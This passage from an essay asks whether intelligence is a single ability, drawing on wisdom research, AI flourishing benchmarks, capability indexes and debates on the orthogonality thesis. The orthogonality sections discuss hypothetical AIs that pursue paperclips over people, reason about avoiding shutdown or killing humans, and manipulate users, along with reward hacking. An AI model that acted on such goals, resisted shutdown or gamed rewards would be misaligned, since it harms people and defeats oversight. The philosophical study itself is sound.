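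One objection is that people can see what is good and still not live by it. Suppose a man whose drinking ended his marriage gives his daughter excellent advice about hers. Aristotle could reply that the man has only "understanding", the ability to judge what people should do, whereas practical wisdom also involves commanding it. But this reply concedes that someone with serious faults can do much of the thinking that practical wisdom requires. Aristotle even grants that a clever bad man calculates correctly, though he ends up with a great evil. Aristotle makes a good case that living well takes character, but a weaker one for counting character as part of intelligence.

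### Test scores and happiness

Most people want to be happy, so if intelligence helps people achieve their goals, intelligent people should be happier. In *Why aren't smart people happier?*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni (2022) argues that they aren't. His explanation is that intelligence tests contain only well-defined problems, however different the questions look, whereas choosing between becoming a dentist or a dancer is a poorly defined one. He concludes that the general factor covers only skill at well-defined problems, and that poorly defined ones need a different skill. He points to Bobby Fischer, who was one of the greatest chess players ever but denied the Holocaust.

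The evidence mostly supports him on happiness. In American survey data collected from 30,346 people over a 50-year period, Mastroianni found a correlation of −0.06 between scores on a short vocabulary test and happiness. Vocabulary accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation. The survey let people choose from only three answers about their happiness, which could hide a weak relationship but is unlikely to hide a strong one. In 2012 Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reviewed 23 studies and found no correlation between individuals' intelligence and their happiness.

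Low scores do seem to matter for happiness. Afia Ali and colleagues (2013) analysed a survey of 6,870 adults in England and found that people with IQs between 70 and 99 were less happy than those with IQs between 120 and 129. About half of the association disappeared when the researchers allowed for income, health, symptoms such as anxiety, and needing help with everyday tasks. Camille Williams and colleagues (2022) found that, among roughly 260,000 British volunteers, the highest scorers were less likely than average scorers to have had an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. The study was about mental illness rather than happiness, and its volunteers were healthier than the general population, but it counts against the idea that very clever people are especially troubled. Intelligence may protect people somewhat against misery without making contented people any happier.

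Mastroianni's explanation is harder to check, because he suggests finding people who are good at poorly defined problems by looking for those who like their lives. Liking one's life can't then also be evidence that the skill makes people happy. One of his readers suggested instead that many people care more about status or money than about happiness, and that clever people are better at getting status and money. Strenze's correlations between intelligence and careers fit this. Temperament also affects happiness, so a person may live admirably and still be gloomy. To test Mastroianni's idea, researchers need a measure of the skill that doesn't rely on happiness.

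### Scoring wise reasoning

Igor Grossmann and his colleagues had developed one. For *A route to well-being* (Grossmann, Na and colleagues, 2013), they interviewed about 240 adults from one Michigan county. Participants read invented newspaper articles about conflicts in unfamiliar countries. In one, Kyrgyz immigrants to Tajikistan wanted to keep their customs while the Tajiks wanted them to assimilate. In a later session, most of the same people read real letters to an advice columnist about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. They said how they thought each conflict would develop and why. Two raters, who did not know the speakers' ages or the purpose of the study, marked the transcripts from 1 to 3 on whether the speaker:

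- considered the viewpoints of the people involved
- expected circumstances to change
- imagined more than one outcome
- recognised the limits of their own knowledge
- looked for a way to resolve the conflict
- looked for a compromise.

People who scored higher on wise reasoning were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and tended to live longer. The associations were modest, ranging from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.33 for brooding less. Intelligence test scores had almost no relationship with wellbeing. The link between wise reasoning and wellbeing remained when Grossmann and colleagues allowed for social and economic position, verbal ability and several personality traits.

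This is the best evidence for Mastroianni's second skill, but the scoring may favour optimists. In the first session the interviewers asked what would happen, so a participant who predicted, perhaps correctly, that both sides would refuse to give way lost marks for compromise. Hopeful people may get higher wisdom scores and also report happier lives. One measure of wellbeing was the share of positive words in the same interviews, so it wasn't independent of the wisdom score. Even if optimism explains none of the result, contentment may help people see both sides of a quarrel, rather than seeing both sides making them content.

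Other measures of wisdom give mixed results. *Wisdom and wellbeing in Polish older adults* found that wiser people reported better wellbeing, partly because they were more inclined to forgive. But *Looking Beyond Linear*, a review of such studies, reports that a measure based on how people discussed their strengths and weaknesses as a friend did not correlate with wellbeing. So the link between wisdom and wellbeing depends a lot on how researchers measure wisdom.

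### Clever people who reason badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has looked for a different gap, between intelligence and rational thinking, by which he means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. In 2008 he and Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the dangerous car was American and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about 51 per cent of them supported it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, were just as biased as the rest.

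Stanovich's explanation is that the instructions on an intelligence test tell people to think hard and what to think about, but in ordinary life people have to notice for themselves that a question needs a second look. A person may therefore be able to reason impartially but seldom feel any need to. Each student saw only one version of the car question, so nothing prompted them to ask whether they would treat an American car the same way.

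However, Stanovich later found that the two overlap considerably. In 2016 he, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking, covering probability, scientific reasoning and resistance to various biases. Total scores correlated about 0.7 with cognitive ability, as strongly as many mental tests correlate with one another. So rational thinking as a whole seems to belong to the positive manifold, though the tendency to favour one's own side largely doesn't. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) assembles questionnaires, tests and games from six areas of rationality research, which researchers can use to look for similar gaps in machines.

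### What a measure of wisdom has to assume

Some definitions of wisdom specify aims as well as ways of thinking. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises several. In Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory, a wise person uses knowledge and skill to achieve the common good, guided by positive ethical values. This means balancing their own interests against those of other people and of society, and the short term against the long term. Doing so takes practical intelligence, but a politician who handles people brilliantly only for his own benefit has practical intelligence without wisdom.

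In 2020 Grossmann and other researchers proposed a common model of wisdom with a moral part and a thinking part. The moral part covers balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing the truth and caring about the common good. The thinking part is metacognition, the monitoring and management of one's own thinking. A person with good metacognition considers the context, takes several perspectives and knows the limits of their knowledge.

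Measuring only the thinking part would avoid moral disputes, but people who use it for bad ends would also qualify. One of Johnson and colleagues' examples of wisdom is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what could have caused it. He could do this equally well for a candidate who would ruin the country. A test that scored only such thinking would measure something close to Aristotle's cleverness. If researchers include the moral part, they have to decide what the common good is. A bully could also meet a standard based on wellbeing, because he may be thoroughly satisfied with his life.

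The assumptions can at least be modest. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, chose aspects of life that nearly everyone wants for their own sake: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. A measure based on these can identify a life that is going badly by almost anyone's standards. But people who agree on the list may weigh its items differently, so the measure can't settle whether a nurse who damages her health by caring for others is living better than one who doesn't.

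### Proposals for wise machines

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI has become clever without becoming wise. In their account, wisdom is for problems that calculation can't solve. Some involve values that can't be put on one scale, or outcomes that can't be listed in advance. Others, such as whether to have children, involve choices that change what the person choosing will want. People manage these problems with rules of thumb and with stories about what could happen, but the rules often conflict. For example, a leading cardiologist may know both that she should trust her own judgement and that she should listen to people who know more. Metacognition lets her recognise that a junior colleague knows this patient's history better, and that the second rule applies.

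Johnson and colleagues suggest measuring wisdom in AI by giving models new versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use with people, and marking the reasoning instead of the decision. They also suggest training a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act accordingly. They would rather align AI with good ways of thinking than with a fixed set of values, because people disagree about values and values change over time.

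Johnson and colleagues hope that wiser machines would also care more about the common good, as people with good metacognition tend to. But this link may exist because people who already care about others make more effort to understand them. A machine that learned to take other people's perspectives without caring about them could use this ability to manipulate people. They list the misuse of wise AI as an open question.

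Thomas Doctor and colleagues (2022) tie intelligence to care, which they define as concern for relieving stress, where stress is the gap between how things are and how they should be. In their view, an agent's intelligence grows with the range of stress it tries to relieve. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it, while a person can work for a world she won't live to see. They suggest modelling AI on the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who vows to relieve the suffering of all living beings. Caring about more things plausibly gives an agent more problems to solve and more reason to learn, but it doesn't ensure success. A new father may care deeply about his crying baby and still have no idea what is wrong.

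### Grading models on human flourishing

Newer benchmarks test whether AI models help people live well. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) builds on VanderWeele's approach, adding finances and faith to his five aspects. More than two thirds of its 1,229 questions have a fixed correct answer. Many of these come from MMLU, including anatomy and nutrition questions for health and moral scenarios for character. The questions without one ask for advice, often in the form "What should I do?"

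AI judges, each playing an expert in one aspect of life, grade the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone could act on it. Advice that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points. Since the highest possible total is 32.5, such advice always scores zero.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, which is the seventh root of their product. One very low score therefore reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3, the best model in mid-2025, scored between 66 and 88 on six aspects and 43 on faith, for an overall score of 72. If its faith score had been 10, its overall score would have been 58, while an ordinary average would have been about 69.

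Scores for knowing the right answers and for giving good advice were very different. GPT-4o mini scored 6 per cent on the fixed-answer questions about character and 85 per cent on the advice. Random guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the question format may have caused the low score. The 85 per cent is also doubtful because GPT-4o mini was one of the judges.

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, show how much such scores depend on which view of the good life is assumed. They put 807 revised questions to 20 models and scored the answers against both the general standard and a Christian one. Scores on the Christian standard were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models aren't neutral between worldviews,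 because they favour personal autonomy and avoid religious commitments. That may be right, but such answers were bound to score lower on a standard that rewards Christian reasoning, and they would presumably fall short of a Buddhist standard in other ways.

These tests use one question and one answer, so they can miss harm that advice does gradually. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. A model does well, for example, if it helps a student to reason towards an answer and badly if it simply does the work. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. Some of the simulated users deliberately put pressure on the models, so these aren't rates for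 ordinary use. An AI judge did the scoring, and the majority of human experts reviewing a case agreed with it in 83.3 per cent of cases. If chance alone would produce agreement in half the cases, this is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Even so, these conversations made nobody's life better or worse. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recommends giving real users established life-satisfaction questionnaires days or weeks later. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that long-term data are hard to collect, so developers also need quick measures that predict how people will be doing later. Until researchers have checked whether the quick measures predict this, a high score mainly shows that a model behaves as experts think a helpful adviser should.

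### Living well with the same aims

People can reason wisely but score low on intelligence tests, or the reverse, and this separation is clearer for wisdom than for building or winning. In Grossmann's Michigan data, wise reasoning correlated 0.25 with vocabulary but only 0.01 with repeating strings of digits. Older participants reasoned more wisely but did worse on tests of mental speed. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, found that people of higher social class, who tend to do better on intelligence tests, reasoned less wisely about conflicts with other people, even when IQ was held constant. However, wisdom scores from the two Michigan sessions correlated only about 0.30, so they may only partly measure a stable ability.

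The separation from peace-making is less clear. Considering both sides, seeking a resolution and looking for compromise account for three of the six marks, and a mediator needs to do all three. Such a test is little guide to other parts of living well, such as choosing a career or keeping one's temper.

Older people reasoned more wisely but had lower mental speed, which suggests that the two abilities have different mechanisms. But the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged, so growing up in different times may explain some of the differences. Experience probably explains some of them too. Younger people might reason just as wisely about family quarrels if they had been through as many.

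Choosing good aims is part of living well, so holding aims equal leaves out part of what living well means. The rest is judgement about how to pursue them, and a 2014 experiment isolated some of that. Grossmann and Ethan Kross randomly assigned people in relationships to imagine that their own partner, or a friend's partner, had been unfaithful. The two groups should have had similar intelligence, experience and values on average, yet people reasoned more wisely about the friend. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own situation from an outsider's point of view. They evidently had the ability but used it less when the trouble was their own, like the drinker who advises his daughter well.

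## Whether "intelligent" describes an ability or passes a judgement

Suppose a minister reached the office she wanted and made her family miserable. One person who knows her calls her highly intelligent, while another says no intelligent person would wreck her home for a job. They agree about everything she did and how well she planned it, so no test of her abilities could settle their disagreement, which is about what deserves praise. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks all talk of intelligence involves this sort of judgement.

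### Praise for a performance

Crane told Arnold in September 2026 that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People who think unintelligently are still thinking, so calling someone's thinking intelligent is a judgement about how well they think. The judgement applies only to the part of the mind that reasons and thinks, so nobody calls the pain system intelligent, however well it works.

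Crane also denies that intelligence has a hidden nature. Water has one, its composition of hydrogen and oxygen, which chemists discovered long after people could recognise water. Many AI theorists hope for a similar discovery about intelligence, so that they could reproduce it in a computer. Crane thinks there is nothing to discover except the various cognitive capacities that people have. In his view, reserving the word "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure is just a choice about how to use it. Some people reason badly about mathematics and logic but understand other people very well, and we call them emotionally intelligent. He concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals. He therefore rejects the idea of superintelligence, which he thinks depends on such a scale.

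Crane cites Gilbert Ryle's remark that people can theorise intelligently or unintelligently. Ryle argued that knowing how to do something doesn't depend on consulting rules, and he treated "intelligently" as a description of how someone does it. One of his examples is a clown who trips and tumbles. A clumsy man makes much the same movements, but the clown makes them on purpose, after a lot of rehearsal, when the children are watching. The clown is doing one thing intelligently, rather than first thinking and then falling.

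If Crane is right, intelligence would be neither one property nor several, because "intelligent" is a term of praise. We use it of the mathematician and the mediator much as we call both a proof and a coat elegant, for reasons that depend on what proofs and coats are for. But Crane accepts that there are facts about human cognitive capacities, so researchers could still apply the three tests for distinct kinds to those capacities, whichever of them we praise.

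Even if "intelligent" is evaluative, intelligence may still have a hidden nature. "Fertile" is partly evaluative too, because farmers call soil fertile when it grows what they want. Soil scientists can still explain why one field yields more than another in terms of several things, including nitrogen, acidity and drainage. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Calling a woman courageous, for example, praises her and also implies that she faced danger. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) count intelligence as a thick concept. Ryle's account fits this view better than it fits Crane's. He thought that people act skilfully if they are ready to notice and correct their mistakes, build on their successes and learn from other people's example. A researcher need not approve of these things to check whether someone does them.

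Crane's denial of a single scale is easier to defend, because any such scale needs arbitrary weights for different abilities. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that was better than people at everything would rank above them however the abilities were weighted. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, like Crane, rejects a single scale, but it allows that a system can have outstanding general intelligence.

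### Fuzzy words and real differences

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He regards concepts as bundles of useful correlations. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would lift more, grip harder and win a fight. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so one word can cover them all. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but we can't necessarily say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

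Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, compared with 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is reasonable both to be surprised that the best chess player in the world scored no higher and to be surprised that someone who stood out only for his chess was in the top one per cent.

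Alexander admits that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights. Both parts of the SAT consist of set problems, and scores on such problems are much more weakly related to income and to how well groups negotiate than to each other. By Alexander's standard, "intelligence" is a very useful word for what schools test, but much less useful for something that the mathematician, the head of government and the mediator all have.

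Comparing Einstein with a toddler doesn't help to decide whether intelligence is one ability, since an adult is also both taller and heavier than a toddler, even though height and weight are separate properties.

Alexander's argument from the history of AI is better. In the 2000s and 2010s, many experts treated general intelligence as a mystical idea and expected progress to come from emotions, bodies or painstaking work on language and vision. OpenAI instead trained very large networks on huge amounts of data, and the networks improved at many tasks at once. This suggests that one cause can improve many cognitive abilities, which is more than Crane's account would lead us to expect. But abilities that share a cause can still be distinct, just as arm strength and leg strength are distinct even though steroids can increase both.

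Alexander also argues that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself, is a coherent idea. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone who opens it can use the steroids to get even stronger. He doesn't claim this proves that an intelligence explosion will happen, but the example does answer Crane, because opening the box takes only a strong grip. Similarly, an AI would only need to be good at designing AI, and nobody would have to place it on a scale with bacteria and philosophers.

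In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry went to humans over thirty years and none went to chimpanzees. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that lets people invent agriculture, write novels and build particle accelerators, though nobody yet understands it well. They think the lack of a definition would not protect us from a machine that outperformed us, just as not understanding combustion would not protect a person caught in a forest fire.

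The warning doesn't depend on a definition, but a label for something real can still cover more than one thing. People had traded jade for centuries before the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the name covered two minerals. The Nobel Prizes don't show whether "intelligence" is like that. They reflect accumulated knowledge as well as brains, although something about human brains presumably made the accumulation possible. Crane could accept all this, say that people have many capacities chimpanzees lack, and take the danger just as seriously.

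Yudkowsky and Soares call a system intelligent because of what it can do, whatever happens inside it. That makes sense for judging how dangerous a machine is. But according to *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, most philosophers agree that observable behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent. Nor can it settle whether intelligence is one property, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Clever Hans, for example, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

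### From clever to good

The two people discussing the minister disagree about whether the praise covers her aims as well as her methods. Myers and Everett investigated what people assume about this in nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In one study, participants read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence. They expected Tom or OmegaAI to be more moral when the intelligence rating was high. Other participants read only about how moral Tom or OmegaAI was, and they expected higher intelligence when the morality was higher. In another study, participants read that a sudden breakthrough had made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. Their moral ratings then rose, and the increase was about 0.9 points larger for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

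In later studies, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards. Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to understand morality better and to be more motivated to act morally.

This doesn't prove that goodness is part of what people mean by "intelligent", because they may just expect the two to go together. With today's AI, there is some reason to expect that. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits the match to intelligence could therefore badly misjudge a capable model that never had such training.

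### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Its orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth, including the people, into paperclips. Stuart Armstrong made the same point by asking how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

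The thesis relies on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is working out effective means to an end, whatever the end is. This is close to what Aristotle called cleverness, and it leaves out practical wisdom. It is hardly surprising that intelligence in this sense can serve any end. The thesis is still a substantial claim, because it might be impossible to become very good at finding means without also acquiring certain aims.

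The words "more or less" matter too. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which it is possible in at least one environment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, gives an example against the strong version. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find if the order is refused, but will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it is obeyed. An intelligent paperclip maker would give up its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

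A thesis about what is possible also doesn't show what is likely. Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not share a social species' concern with loyalty, free-riders or reputation. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accepts this as a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but argues that people treat it as support for a stronger claim and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair when someone argues from "could have any goal" to "will probably have a bad one". Estimating that probability requires evidence about how developers train AI.

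*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. But even if intelligence always comes with some values, they need not be kind ones, as when a fox learns about hens in order to eat them.

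### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for AI catastrophe of changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it could lead to our extinction.

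Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably. But "intelligence" means general intelligence, like a person's but greater, in the first premise and instrumental reasoning in the second. An argument that switches meanings like this proves nothing. Banks lend money and rivers have banks, but it doesn't follow that rivers have something that lends money.

Using one meaning throughout doesn't help, in their view. People can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could realise that it was pointless. A system that surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. But a system with only instrumental intelligence might be like AlphaGo, which plays Go brilliantly but has no information about the rest of the world.

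Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. To be dangerous, an AI would have to think like the general. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who warn of catastrophe suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

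The best reply is that the agent could have this thought without acting on it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that an agent needs some standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maker that considers preserving ecosystems instead will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and will usually decide against it. Müller and Cannon's example of a general supports him, because she gives up a battle while still wanting to win the war, so her decision is instrumental too. A general who decided that the war was not worth winning would be a better example for them.

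When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't discover and adopt a worthier goal, Häggström answered that in that case its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular. It assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates skill at moral reasoning from the motive to act on it. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and not care about being good. Dung suggests that some psychopaths are like this. He answers the objection that people do revise their final goals by saying that they don't revise basic drives such as hunger. This is questionable, since hunger strikers override that drive for a cause, though they may be serving another goal they already had. His evidence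 from AI is better. Developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, and some programs have skilfully collected points by going in circles instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world skills from just any reward.

We can therefore repair the argument by using one definition of "intelligent" throughout, such as being better than people at nearly every cognitive task, including moral reasoning. But the second premise then becomes the claim that such a system could pursue a worthless or harmful goal. That claim doesn't follow from the definition, and nobody has demonstrated it.

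Moral philosophy offers one way to deny that premise. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them is enough to make it act on them, then a superintelligence would behave morally. Häggström calls this combination a tall order. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate.

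Dung argues that even this view of motivation offers little protection, because it is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the view implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Häggström adds that acting on objective morality might be bad for people. If pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

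### Three meanings in one book

One critic of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* finds that the book uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

The critic thinks Bostrom's argument for rapid self-improvement mixes the first two. An AI that surpassed people at every cognitive task would be better at designing AI, but its progress would speed up as Bostrom describes only if all its abilities improved together as one quantity. If its programming improved every month but its judgement about which experiments to run did not, it would soon be writing excellent code for poor experiments. A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. That is possible, but then we need evidence about each ability.

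The critic also considers it extremely unlikely that a machine able to write poetry and think deeply about the good life would want only paperclips. The same reader answered that many people with a deep grasp of literature and philosophy have had terrible aims. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, joined the Nazi Party in 1933. His case shows that reflection doesn't guarantee good aims, but it is weaker evidence that a reflective mind could care only about paperclips.

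### Understanding and caring

The same difference in meaning came up when the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Stuart Russell debated whether the quest for true AI is a great existential risk. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that specifying in advance everything people care about is very hard. The write-up concludes that Russell was talking about the power to influence the future, while Mitchell was talking about something closer to being friendly and helpful.

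Mitchell's point is partly about ability, because a machine that regularly misunderstood people would also be bad at deceiving or persuading them, and so might never gain access to the world's energy supply. But a machine could understand an instruction perfectly and still have no goal of following it. One commenter compared such a machine to a person who learns what their parents wanted them to want but keeps their own desires. Another suspected that "intelligence" was being used as an "applause light", a word that people attach to whatever they approve of.

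The philosopher David Pearce wants the definition to include much more. He calls what IQ tests measure a "mind-blind" tool-kit, useful for mathematics and science but only one part of intelligence. He thinks a full superintelligence would also need a unified conscious mind, the ability to take other people's perspectives and solve problems with them, and the ability to tell the important from the trivial. To illustrate the last of these, he contrasts people who can instantly name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous mathematical problem.

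Pearce is right that a test for a social species should cover dealing with others. But requiring perspective-taking wouldn't guarantee compassion, since swindlers are good at it. Distinguishing the important from the trivial also depends on values. The paperclip maker could make that distinction efficiently by its own standard. Pearce admits that what matters is "hugely contentious".

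## What AI capability scores measure

People often compare AI models by a single number, though they may never agree on what "intelligent" means. One of the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath. In September 2026 Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The newer model may have more of one general ability, or OpenAI may have improved many unrelated abilities at once.

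### Putting models on one scale

A capability index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A plain average would be misleading because models take different tests. Older models mostly took easy benchmarks that developers have since dropped, so a new model could be better at everything and still have a lower average.

Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

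expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

A model whose ECI equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The first ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs for unusual tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should therefore score 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 and 59 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 167, the formula predicts 99 and 85 per cent.

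Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, looking for values that make the observed scores likely. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73 per cent on the old benchmark and 50 per cent on the new one, so the new one must be ten points harder. Model B scores 73 per cent on the new benchmark, which puts it ten points above A. B hasn't been tested on the old benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score 88 per cent.

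Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024 and scores 137. The full o1, from that December, scores 143, and o3, from the following April, scores 147. Since o1-mini, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI says a ten-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. The objection is sound, because Epoch could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curve that relates it to benchmark scores, and predict exactly the same scores. The index is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how much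 better one is than another.

Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

### One factor, or three

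A single number fits the data fairly well because different benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports median correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between benchmarks, whether they are in the same category or different ones.

These figures bear on construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains the two main checks. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a history quiz. If they don't, the scores provide no evidence for a mathematical ability separate from general skill at benchmarks. In Epoch's data, benchmarks in the same category do correlate, but not clearly more strongly than benchmarks in different categories.

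A score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to ability. A model may have seen the questions in training, or the answer key may contain mistakes. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems altered scores drastically.

The first factor analysis of language models, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, covered 29 models. According to Kearns, it found three correlated factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though the statistical fit was poor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained 66 per cent of the variance. They had expected separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning, as in people, but found only one besides the general factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. In their paper's title, they ask whether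 the result indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Achievement could produce the same pattern, because a model trained on more material in every subject would also do well on every test.

*ADELE technical blog* uses the conflict between three-factor and one-factor results to argue that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

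In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. This pattern is stronger than in most batteries of human tests. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

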